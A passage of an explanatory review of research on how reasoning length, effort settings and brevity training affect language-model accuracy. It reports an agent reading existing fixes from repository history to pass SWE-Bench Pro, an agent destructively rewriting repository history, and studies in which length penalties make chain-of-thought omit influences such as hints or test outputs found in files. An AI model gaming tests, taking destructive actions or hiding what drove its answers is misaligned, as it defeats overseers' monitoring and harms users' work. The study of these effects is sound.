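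The selection also makes some of the gain likely even if brevity does nothing. Suppose a model's mistakes depend partly on how the problems are worded. If the problems it missed are reworded, it will get many of them right, even if the new wording is no better. Hakim's control condition reused the original prompts, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so the control run would largely have repeated the original failures. The brief prompt changed the wording, which gave the models another chance to answer correctly.

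The results partly fit this explanation. The large models gained 21.5 points with the answer-only prompt, which removed reasoning instead of trimming it. The small models, whose successes had helped select the problems, did worse under both new prompts. But they lost only 3.1 points under the brief prompt. Selection alone would probably have lowered their scores more, so brevity may have had some real effect.

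Another problem is that the brief prompts changed the instructions on answer format as well as length. BoolQ, one of the five benchmarks, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its original prompt told the models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", while the brief version allowed ten words and asked for a reason. On these questions, the gap between small and large models widened slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. The original multiple-choice prompts gave no instructions, and the scoring software marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice of letter. The brief prompt told the models to give the letter. On ARC-Easy, one of the multiple-choice sets, the gap shrank from 71.4 to 18.8 points.

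So some large models may have given the right answer in a form that the software missed. Hakim explains the BoolQ result differently, arguing that a model needs room to combine several sentences of the passage. Hakim also checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. This suggests that scoring was reliable across the benchmarks as a whole, but mistakes would tend to be more common among problems selected for low scores.

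The reversals in the title come from GSM8K and a set of science and mathematics questions, where the large models overtook the small ones when told to be brief. These benchmarks contributed 13 and 11 of the selected problems. Hakim acknowledges choosing large models with a stronger tendency to overthink, and treats the narrowing of the overall gap as an upper bound. To show how much of the gain remains without the effect of selecting problems, a study could test the brief prompt on a random sample, or choose the problems with one neutral wording and measure the control with another.

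### Short answers to factual questions

Mathematics replies can be scored on the final answer alone, but when a model shortens its reply to a factual question, what it leaves out may matter. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, reported in 2025 from its Phare benchmark that requests for short answers raised the rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. One possible reason is that a short reply leaves little room to correct a mistake in the question, as when someone asks why a battle was lost when it was actually won.

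*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) at first seems to find the opposite. It studies systems in which a model answers questions from retrieved documents. For 50 questions, the researchers kept the documents the same and varied only the requested answer length. Another language model then split each answer into claims and scored how well the documents supported them, from 0 to 1.

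| Request | Average length (tokens) | Score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No length specified | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed answer | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Short answers scored much better than detailed ones before adjustment for length. Levy and colleagues then estimated how the score changes with the logarithm of length across all 150 answers. Once they removed that effect, the detailed answers scored better. They conclude that the short answers had looked better because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

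The strength of this effect depends on the scoring rule. Suppose every claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with one claim is then entirely correct 95% of the time, and an answer with ten claims only 60% of the time. A test that fails an answer for any false claim will favor short answers, even though the model is no more careful when it is brief. A test that measures the share of supported claims would give both answers 95% on average. That score would fall with length only if the additional claims were less well supported than the first. This is plausible, since a model asked for one sentence will usually pick the fact stated most clearly in the documents.

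Neither rule counts omissions, so a reply that lists one documented side effect of a drug and nothing else gets a perfect score. A reply with nine documented side effects and one undocumented one gets 0.9, although most patients would learn more from it.

The adjustment has two weaknesses. First, the prompts produced answers of such different lengths that there may be few short and detailed answers of similar length to compare. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that read images by the data company DatologyAI, treats one pair of models as impossible to compare at equal length because only 2.2% of their output lengths overlapped. Second, length had almost no relation to the score among the short answers but a clear one among the detailed answers, so one trend doesn't describe both. The reversal is a good reason to distrust the raw advantage of short answers,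 but it's weak evidence that longer answers are more truthful.

In another test by Levy and colleagues, longer answers scored higher even without adjustment, at 0.774 compared with 0.613 for one-sentence answers. The prompt for the longer answers also told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the documents didn't contain the answer. Those instructions may have mattered more than the length.

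Scoring can also be biased against short answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes in its review of earlier work that language models judging the overall quality of replies tend to rate longer ones higher. In one case, correcting for length raised the correlation between an automatic ranking of chatbots and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Whether a concise answer beats a longer one can therefore depend on whether a claim checker or a quality judge scores them.

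### How developers build effort settings

In most cases, developers have trained the model to respond to an effort setting, so lowering it is more than a systematic way of asking for brevity. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the methods that developers have disclosed. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained a single model to imitate them. Kimi K3's developers penalized runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem, counting both the model's reasoning and the text it sends to tools. During reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a number representing effort and penalized it for every token.

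A hypothetical example shows how a penalty per token can produce different effort levels. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a check that takes 2,000 tokens raises the chance of a correct answer from 85% to 90%. The check adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If the penalty is 0.00005 per token, the check loses 0.1 in penalties, and training will discourage it. If the penalty is 0.00001 per token, the check loses only 0.02, and training will encourage it. A model trained under both penalties, with a label showing which one applies, will tend to check its work when the penalty is low and skip the check when it is high.

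This kind of training works on averages. Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure that a model at high effort will solve every question it can solve at low effort. Effort levels also don't always differ only in length. According to Raschka, the Ultra level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four agents.

### Accuracy at different effort levels

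Sun and colleagues varied only the effort setting of eight models from 2026 and tested them on competition mathematics, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and two sets of agent tasks. Agents work at a computer's command line in Terminal-Bench and change the code of existing software in SWE-Bench Pro.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had not solved at low effort, but failed all four attempts at 5 that it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight.

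The drop from 76 to 73 is not good evidence that the extra effort did harm. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and a model that solves a task once can fail it on a second try at the same level. If each of the 13 changed tasks were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen more than half the time. In a follow-up with four runs per task, tasks flipped about as often as chance would predict. Still, the extra level brought no visible gain on tasks that Sol could mostly solve already. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

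For agents, the effort setting changes what the model does as well as how long it reasons. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents could access each program's history, which sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort setting. Published accuracy gains from higher effort may therefore come partly from models searching harder for an existing answer.

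Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, with mixed results. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, although the lower number had been enough. GLM-5.2 passed a task at lower effort that it failed at maximum effort. The task was to remove sensitive information from a code repository, and at maximum effort the model did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted something the test required it to keep.

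On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, extra-high effort cost about 2.5 times as much as low effort on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times as much on SWE-Bench Pro. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running it with no reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as low effort because it had to reread the growing record of its work at each step.

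Since no single effort level was best for every task, Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest level and rerunning a task at the highest level only if the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 76.1% at its highest level alone to 83.0%, at 8.7% lower cost. Kimi K3's score rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, at 30.5% lower cost. The comparison favors this method because it allows a second attempt at a failed task, while fixed effort allows only one. The method also needs a reliable check of the result, as did the best method in Lee and colleagues' study. When the models chose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

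### When more effort does not help

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. Accuracy also declined little on tasks from an earlier contest, on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues therefore designed five main tasks to bring out the effect, along with 15 tasks related to safety. They counted a decline in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the ranges of uncertainty didn't overlap. Some combinations of model and task met this standard, so longer reasoning can lower accuracy. But because the researchers were looking for such cases, their results can't show how often users will encounter them.

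In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested a more natural but noisy task, predicting stock prices. They had models from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families rank 100 American stocks on 241 trading days in 2024, using numerical data, news, or news with the company names removed. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest, holding each position for five days. Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning, or with minimal reasoning for Gemini, whose reasoning they couldn't switch off completely.

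None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The largest estimate was about 0.06 percentage points a day in favor of reasoning, with a 95% range from −0.07 to +0.20. Ranges this wide are consistent with both useful gains and serious losses. Most of the portfolios lost money with or without reasoning, which suggests that the models had little ability to predict these prices.

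The label "low" also covered very different amounts of reasoning. Judging by the totals, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about 90 reasoning tokens for each batch of 25 stocks at low effort, so its results barely test reasoning. Chen and Wang ran DeepSeek at low, high and maximum effort, and it averaged about 22,000 tokens per batch across those levels. Its returns didn't rise steadily with effort. With the news that included company names, returns fell when effort went from none to low, hardly changed at high, and recovered only part of the loss at maximum.

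Chen and Wang classify one result as harm. They ran DeepSeek three times on the news from 48 of the dates, with company names removed, and low effort lowered returns by about 0.09 percentage points a day. All three runs agreed, which rules out chance variation in the model's output, but they covered the same days in the same market, so the result could still be specific to those dates. Over the full year, the estimate for the same comparison was slightly positive.

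## Experiments that train models to reason in fewer tokens

Developers can retrain a model to reason briefly by default, so that users don't have to ask for brevity with every question. They usually do this in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example solutions chosen for being short. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and earns less reward the longer they are.

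### Learning to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and phi-3-mini, to skip reasoning steps. They created three tasks in which every step is known: rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

They first trained a model on full solutions, each labeled with its length, as in "Solve it in 4 steps". They then asked the model to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. They kept the solutions that were correct and short enough, added them to the full solutions, trained on the combined set, and repeated this for five rounds. They also trained a model on each combined set without the step counts and tested that model, since users rarely know how many steps a problem needs.

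On the equations, only 8% of the first solutions with one step removed were correct, and only 3% of those with two removed. By the end, more than 90% were correct. On the other two tasks, the models at first didn't use fewer steps when asked, so the researchers had to start them with artificially shortened examples.

The table shows Llama 2's accuracy in percent after training on full solutions only and after five rounds of skipping. The harder problems were longer than any in training. For example, the hardest sums added two numbers of four to seven digits, while the numbers in the training sums had at most three digits.

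| Task | Training | Familiar | Harder | Hardest | Average steps, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Full | 99.9 | 85.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Equations | Skipping | 99.8 | 90.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Addition | Full | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Addition | Skipping | 99.2 | 14.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Directions | Full | 100.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | 7.0 |
| Directions | Skipping | 100.0 | 89.3 | 51.8 | 6.5 |

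Skipping steps barely reduced accuracy on familiar problems and usually raised it on longer ones. Extra training on the full solutions didn't produce the same gains. A shorter solution has fewer places for errors, as in the error-accumulation model, and the models also learned to add several digits at once.

These are small gains on artificial tasks, though. Llama 2 still failed 95% of the hardest sums. Its score on the hardest equations averaged 8.1% over three runs but was 14.3% in the experiment that controlled for extra training, so that score isn't very stable. The training data also included full solutions throughout, which may have preserved the models' ability to write every step.

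A reasoning model's traces are looser, and nobody knows in advance which steps are necessary. A common substitute is to sample several solutions and train on the shortest correct one. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight solutions per problem in *Correct, Concise and Complete*. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.7%, but it used only 9% fewer tokens. This method also skews the training examples towards easy problems, because a problem is left out if all eight solutions are wrong.

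### The price of a token

Reinforcement learning usually shortens reasoning more. The simplest reward for an answer is

R = correctness − λ × relative length,

where correctness is 1 or 0, relative length is the number of tokens divided by the maximum allowed, and λ sets the price of length.

Suppose a model could settle into either of two habits, which researchers call policies. The long policy gets 90% of answers right and uses 0.8 of the allowed length on average. The short policy gets 82% right and uses 0.3. Their average rewards are 0.90 − 0.8λ and 0.82 − 0.3λ, which are equal at λ = 0.16. At λ = 0.1, the long policy earns more, 0.82 against 0.79. At λ = 0.2, the short policy earns more, 0.76 against 0.74, so training will favor it even though it gets 8 more questions in every 100 wrong. The training has worked as designed, because at λ = 0.2 the developer's reward treats saving half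 of the allowed length as worth 10 points of accuracy.

Those 8 points may also come from a few questions. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions are easy and the model gets 78 of them right under either policy. It then gets 12 of the 20 hard questions right with the long policy and 4 with the short one, so its accuracy on hard questions drops from 60% to 20%.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a penalty of 0.005 per token when training Llama 3.2 1B. After 50 training steps, the average response to a GSM8K problem had shrunk from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The reward still rose, because using 49 fewer tokens added about 0.25 and the lower accuracy subtracted only 0.18. The responses were already short before training, so they probably contained little that the model could safely drop.

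A stronger penalty on length can also worsen the trade-off between length and accuracy. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), longer answers were more often wrong at the start of training, which left room to shorten them, but this link weakened as training went on. With a larger penalty weight λ, the models shortened their answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length, including on competition problems they had not trained on. *ExpThink* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a long correct answer received no more reward than a wrong one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers, and scored 43.6% on MATH-500. When long correct answers received half of the normal reward instead, it scored 82.2%.

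### Training that collapses

In practice, a model keeps changing during training, unlike the fixed options in the two-policy example, and its reasoning can become much too short. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for up to 1,200 steps with different rewards. One was the reward above with λ = 0.3, and others gave a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. The table shows some of the results.

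| Reward for length | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens | OlympiadBench (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 | 5,553 | 55.3 | 9,579 |
| None, correctness only | 88.8 | 4,091 | 56.2 | 7,982 |
| Penalty on every answer | 68.0 | 561 | 32.5 | 1,222 |
| Fixed bonus, correct answers only | 84.4 | 2,255 | 33.2 | 4,767 |
| Adaptive bonus, correct answers only | 88.4 | 2,134 | 55.3 | 5,177 |

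After 400 steps, the model with the penalty on every answer scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with 41% fewer tokens, but it later collapsed. If the experiment had stopped at step 400, the results would have shown only a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for using fewer tokens.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to how GRPO, their training algorithm, compares answers. The model writes a group of 16 answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. When some answers are right and some wrong, correctness dominates the comparison. When all are wrong, only their lengths differ in reward, so on questions the model can't solve, it learns only to write shorter answers. For example, if a group had just two answers, both wrong, of 4,000 and 4,100 tokens, their rewards would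 differ by a tiny amount, but after the division the shorter would score +1 and the longer −1, whether λ is 0.3 or 0.01.

This would explain why even a penalty of 0.01 on wrong answers ended in collapse, but the argument has gaps. The paper says the scaled scores can grow without limit, though in a group of 16 they can't exceed about 3.9. The formula printed for the runs with small penalties also deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Either the formula has a sign error or something else caused those collapses.

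The pattern is fairly strong. Training collapsed with all eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, but with only one of the six others. That method, which used the fixed bonus for correct answers, was stable in the run shown in the table but collapsed in another that differed only in its random starting point. The collapsed run ended at 59.6% on MATH-500 with 591 tokens.

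In the two-policy example, penalizing only correct answers for length would make little difference. If right and wrong answers were equally long, the switch to the short policy would come at a λ of about 0.17 instead of 0.16. The benefit of exempting wrong answers therefore seems to come from how training unfolds, and the exemption doesn't remove the basic tradeoff between accuracy and length.

### Different ways to charge for length

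The crudest approach is to set a fixed token limit. ThinkPrune, one of the models compared below, was trained under a limit that its developers tightened in rounds. This method doesn't reward a model for shortening an answer that already fits, and it sets the same limit for hard and easy problems.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) penalizes length only in correct answers, comparing each one's length with that of other correct answers to the same question. With the penalty weight set to 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95. A wrong answer gets 0, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward, however long it is.

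Rakotonirina and colleagues penalize a model for the tokens it generates after the correct answer first appears in a trace. The penalty is the share of the trace that those tokens make up, so if the answer appears after 1,200 of 3,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.6. It doesn't count tokens the model uses to correct an earlier wrong answer.

The researchers combined this penalty with fine-tuning on the shortest correct solutions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0% with 24% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.8% to 72.1% with 41% fewer. On the two AIME tests, the trained 8B model scored higher and used fewer tokens than the original model did with its trace cut at the first correct answer. So training had also shortened the reasoning that leads to the first correct answer, which the penalty didn't directly target.

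Other developers penalize length less on hard questions. One method, ALP, multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts at a question that the model gets right, so the penalty per token is ten times as large on a question it solves every time as on one it solves a tenth of the time. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar penalty, but applies it to correct answers only when they come close to the maximum length.

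*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares penalizing the whole reasoning trace with penalizing individual steps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and six benchmarks. The whole-trace penalty halved the tokens and left average accuracy about the same, at 42.6% compared with 42.3% before training. An adaptive penalty on each step cut tokens by 56% and raised accuracy to 46.5%. The same training without any penalty reached 45.7%, so most of that gain had little to do with shorter reasoning.

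Studies often compare a model trained for brevity with the original model, which mixes the effect of shorter reasoning with the effect of extra training in mathematics. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) avoided this problem by training many versions of the same models under matched conditions, changing only the type and strength of the length control. On many benchmarks, accuracy was highest at a middle length. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when it learned to use about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when it trained with no length penalty and used over 12,000.

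However, when Nohara and colleagues took the answer each model gave most often across repeated attempts, it was right on more problems as length increased, even where single attempts had stopped improving. For example, two models might each attempt two problems ten times. The shorter-reasoning model gets 9 attempts right on one problem and 3 on the other, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. The longer-reasoning model gets 6 and 5 right, with its wrong answers scattered. The shorter-reasoning model has more right answers, 12 against 11, but by majority vote it solves one problem and the longer-reasoning model solves both. How much a penalty reduces accuracy can therefore depend on whether the user takes one answer or a vote.

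### Learning when to reason

Some developers train models to decide whether to open a thinking section. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to control how long it reasons when it does think.

They first run the original model 16 times on each training question and record how often it is right and how many tokens it uses. During training, they make the new model think in half of its attempts and skip the thinking section in the other half, because a model that always thinks could not learn when thinking is unnecessary. A correct answer without thinking earns a bonus of 0.05. A correct answer with thinking earns a smaller bonus that decreases with length, and decreases faster on questions that the original model usually solved. If the original model always solved a question, halving a trace of average length raises the bonus from about 0.020 to 0.032. The incentive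 to shorten is much weaker if it solved the question one time in ten, since the same halving raises the bonus only from 0.046 to 0.048.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use its thinking section more often on harder problems. On MATH-500, it used the section for about a fifth of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. On AIME, it used the section every time. On OlympiadBench, its responses without the section still averaged 1,086 tokens, so they were not direct answers.

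On AIME 2024, it solved 56.0% of problems within three attempts, compared with 46.0% for the original model, and used 28% fewer tokens. The option to skip thinking can't have caused this, because the model never skipped thinking there. A version trained without the option did about as well, at 57.3%. DeepScaleR, which other researchers trained on the same problems, scored 58.0% with even fewer tokens, though Shim and colleagues don't count it among the efficiency methods. The option did save tokens on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. The model with the option used 1,052 tokens there, compared with 1,652 for the one without it, but was about one point less accurate.

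### Whether accuracy holds on harder questions

Shim and colleagues also compared their model with others built on the same small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Besides ThinkPrune and DeepScaleR, these include LASER, which was trained with a bonus tied to a target length, and LC-R1, whose training removes everything in a trace after the part that is sufficient for the answer. AdaptThink and Thinkless learned when to think. The table shows results on the easiest and hardest of the five levels in MATH-500.

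| Model | Easiest (%) | Tokens | Hardest (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1 | 1,199 | 71.0 | 6,830 |
| LC-R1 | 90.2 | 626 | 59.3 | 3,880 |
| AdaptThink | 94.4 | 512 | 65.2 | 2,525 |
| ThinkPrune | 93.0 | 770 | 66.6 | 3,068 |
| LASER | 91.2 | 898 | 69.6 | 4,056 |
| When2Think | 95.8 | 619 | 70.7 | 4,554 |
| Thinkless | 95.8 | 1,374 | 71.3 | 5,668 |
| DeepScaleR | 94.0 | 1,250 | 75.8 | 4,703 |

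No model lost more than 2 points on the easiest problems, but three lost between 4 and 12 points on the hardest. Scores on the hardest level varied by 2 to 4 points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The number of tokens alone doesn't predict the loss, since LC-R1 used more tokens than ThinkPrune or AdaptThink and did worse than both.

Accuracy can also fall more on hard problems when the average result looks good. Lee and colleagues' adaptive bonus cut tokens by 62% on MATH-500 and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, but accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Their stable run with a fixed bonus lost 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 22 on the harder OlympiadBench. Nohara and colleagues' sweep also has an exception on its hardest test, AIME 2025, where two of the three models kept improving with length. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% in its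 shortest version to 35.6% in its longest.

The adaptive bonus raised accuracy on the hard problems of AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 36.7%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Before training, the model averaged 13,298 tokens on these problems under a limit of 16,384, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. Some of the gain may come only from finishing more attempts within the limit.

Results are mixed on material the models weren't trained on. Rakotonirina and colleagues' 8B model, trained only on mathematics, also wrote shorter answers to questions about science, programming, common sense and long documents, but on programming and long documents it saved only 8–14% of tokens and lost up to 2 points. When2Think gained 2.7 to 5.3 points on subjects ranging from law to chemistry and used 8–16% fewer tokens, but it almost never skipped thinking outside mathematics, so that part of its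 training hardly carried over. The small Llama model lost a larger share of its correct answers on the unfamiliar GSM-Hard problems (47%) than on GSM8K (34%).

### Length and content

A length penalty should lower accuracy only if it removes useful work as well as repetition. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate useful work from repetition in 25 existing models, without training them to reason more briefly. They sampled many solutions to each question and paired a short one with another at least 1.5 times as long, choosing pairs that a second language model judged to follow the same plan.

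Matching the plans matters because models write more when they have trouble solving a problem. Among Qwen3-4B's unmatched solutions, longer ones were clearly less accurate, but among matched pairs the difference almost vanished. On MATH-500, the longer solution was 0.5 points less accurate in reasoning models from a range of developers, and 1.9 points more accurate in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

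Wang and Reid then had a language model label the purpose of the extra text, without telling it which solutions were correct. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference to whether the longer solution was the correct one. But in the DeepSeek models, longer solutions more often contained a check, or a test of the answer by substitution, when they were right and the short one was wrong.

In a separate experiment, models received either a concise solution or the same solution padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding had little effect, but adding a similar amount of text that explained the reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points.

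Length may still matter. By requiring the same plan, Wang and Reid excluded cases where a model used its extra tokens to abandon a bad approach and find a better one, and long reasoning may help most in those cases. Their result may explain why the methods in the table above can save similar numbers of tokens but lose different amounts of accuracy. An ordinary length penalty penalizes a token used for checking as much as one used for repetition.

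Training with a penalty meant to reduce repetition can also make a model check its answers less. Before training, Qwen3-8B found the answer to one AIME problem and then verified it seven times, once by a different method. After training, it verified the answer less often or not at all. Rakotonirina and colleagues note that their trained models make fewer independent checks in general, and that this may affect performance.

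### What an accuracy test misses

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out why it did what it did. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) uses questions that contain hints to test how training that rewards brevity affects this kind of monitoring. Accuracy stayed mostly the same, but the models' reasoning less often mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers.

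Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favors option B. A model picks C without the note and B with it. One trace reads "The professor suggests B, and the second condition could support that, so B". A shorter one reads "The second condition supports B". Both give the same answer and score the same on accuracy, but only the first shows that the note played a part. If the reward is correctness minus length, the words about the professor lower the reward without making the answer more correct, so training favors removing them whether or not the note still affects the answer.

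The same omission could hide a more serious influence, such as expected output that a model found in a file and used to pass a programming test. A developer who compared only accuracy and token counts before and after training would see the same accuracy with fewer tokens. To detect that the reasoning now leaves out such influences, the developer has to plant influences whose effect on the answer is known and count how often the reasoning mentions them.

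## Studies of reasoning that models shorten on their own

The length of a model's reasoning also varies without a set limit or a request for brevity. A model may write 4,000 tokens on a question in one run and 12,000 in the next, drop an idea before working it through, or stop sooner because of unrelated text earlier in the prompt. Researchers often study this by comparing long finished traces with short ones, but a simple comparison can suggest the opposite of length's true effect on accuracy.

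### Why longer traces can look worse

Models write more on hard questions, and they also get more of them wrong. If a model answered 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the longer traces would tend to come from the hard ones and contain more wrong answers.

| Questions | Short traces, right answers | Long traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
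| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long traces are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 27 points less accurate overall because most of them come from hard questions. A developer who saw only the overall result might shorten the model's reasoning and make it less accurate. Unfinished runs were misleading in the same way in the experiments with fixed limits.

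Sorting questions into easy and hard doesn't fully solve the problem, because some hard questions are harder than others. It is safer to run the model many times on the same question and compare the runs.

### Long and short traces for the same question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares short and long reasoning traces from four open reasoning models. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 90 competition mathematics problems and to each science question in GPQA Diamond. For each question, they scored the answer with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The table shows accuracy in percent.

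| Model | Math, shortest | Math, random | Math, longest | Science, shortest | Science, random | Science, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

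Hassid and colleagues report that the shortest trace was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. This figure is in percentage points and comes from the Nemotron model, which solved 57 of the 90 mathematics problems with its shortest traces and 26 with its longest. The longest trace did clearly worse for every model. The advantage of the shortest trace over a random one is less certain. QwQ-32B solved two more mathematics problems with its shortest traces than with random ones, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no advantage on the science questions.

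When a short and a long trace answer the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain why the short one is more often correct. But this doesn't prove that length causes errors. A model may find a good approach at once in one run and finish quickly, but keep searching in another. The second trace is then long because the model hasn't found a good approach, and cutting it short wouldn't help it find one. Experiments that cut traces at fixed points support this explanation, because stopping a run early usually lowered accuracy.

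Hassid and colleagues also excluded runs that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Many of these were probably stuck in a loop, so counting them as wrong would have made long traces look even worse. A few might have reached the right answer with a higher limit.

Harder questions still needed longer reasoning. Nemotron averaged 5,700 tokens on the third of the mathematics problems that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third. On the hardest third of the science questions, traces were no shorter for right answers than for wrong ones, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 17,900 tokens for both.

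A user can benefit from the pattern without knowing its cause. Hassid and colleagues propose starting several runs in parallel, stopping them all once the first one or the first three finish, and taking a vote among the finished answers. Using only the first answer let Nemotron match an ordinary majority vote with up to 40% fewer tokens. In the other three models, the ordinary vote did better than the first answer at larger token budgets, but voting among the first three answers still beat the ordinary vote. Both versions use only traces that the model ended by itself, so their success doesn't suggest that interrupting a single run would work as well.

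Hassid and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which comes closer to testing cause and effect. They had QwQ-32B solve 1,000 problems ten times each, then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest, the longest or a random solution to each problem. The copy trained on the shortest solutions got 57.9% of the competition problems right, compared with 56.0% for the copy trained on the longest and 56.3% for the copy trained on random ones. It also used 5.8% fewer tokens than the copy trained on random solutions. These differences are much smaller than those in the table. The shortest solutions were probably also right more often, which may explain some of the gain.

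### Good ideas that models drop

In Hassid and colleagues' study, traces with wrong answers also contained more words that signal a change of direction, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". Nemotron averaged 269 of these words in wrong mathematics traces and 106 in right ones. A model that often changes direction could be rejecting bad ideas or dropping good ones too early. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which it was, and called dropping good ideas too early "underthinking".

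Wang and colleagues first divided each trace into "thoughts", stretches of text that each pursue one approach. Llama 3.3 70B looked for phrases such as "alternatively" and judged whether each one marked a real change of approach or was just a habit of style. Two other models then read each thought along with the problem and its correct answer, and rated how likely the thought was to lead to that answer if carried through. If either model gave the highest rating, they counted the thought as correct.

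Their metric measures how much of a wrong answer came after the first correct thought. If a model gave N wrong answers, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the i-th one, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought, then the underthinking score is

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ).

In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens and went through 25 thoughts, switching approach each time. The first thought took 411 tokens and correctly recognized that the equations in the problem described ellipses. The model then abandoned this idea and eventually guessed. This answer scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong answer without any correct thought scores 0, because the model didn't abandon a correct idea.

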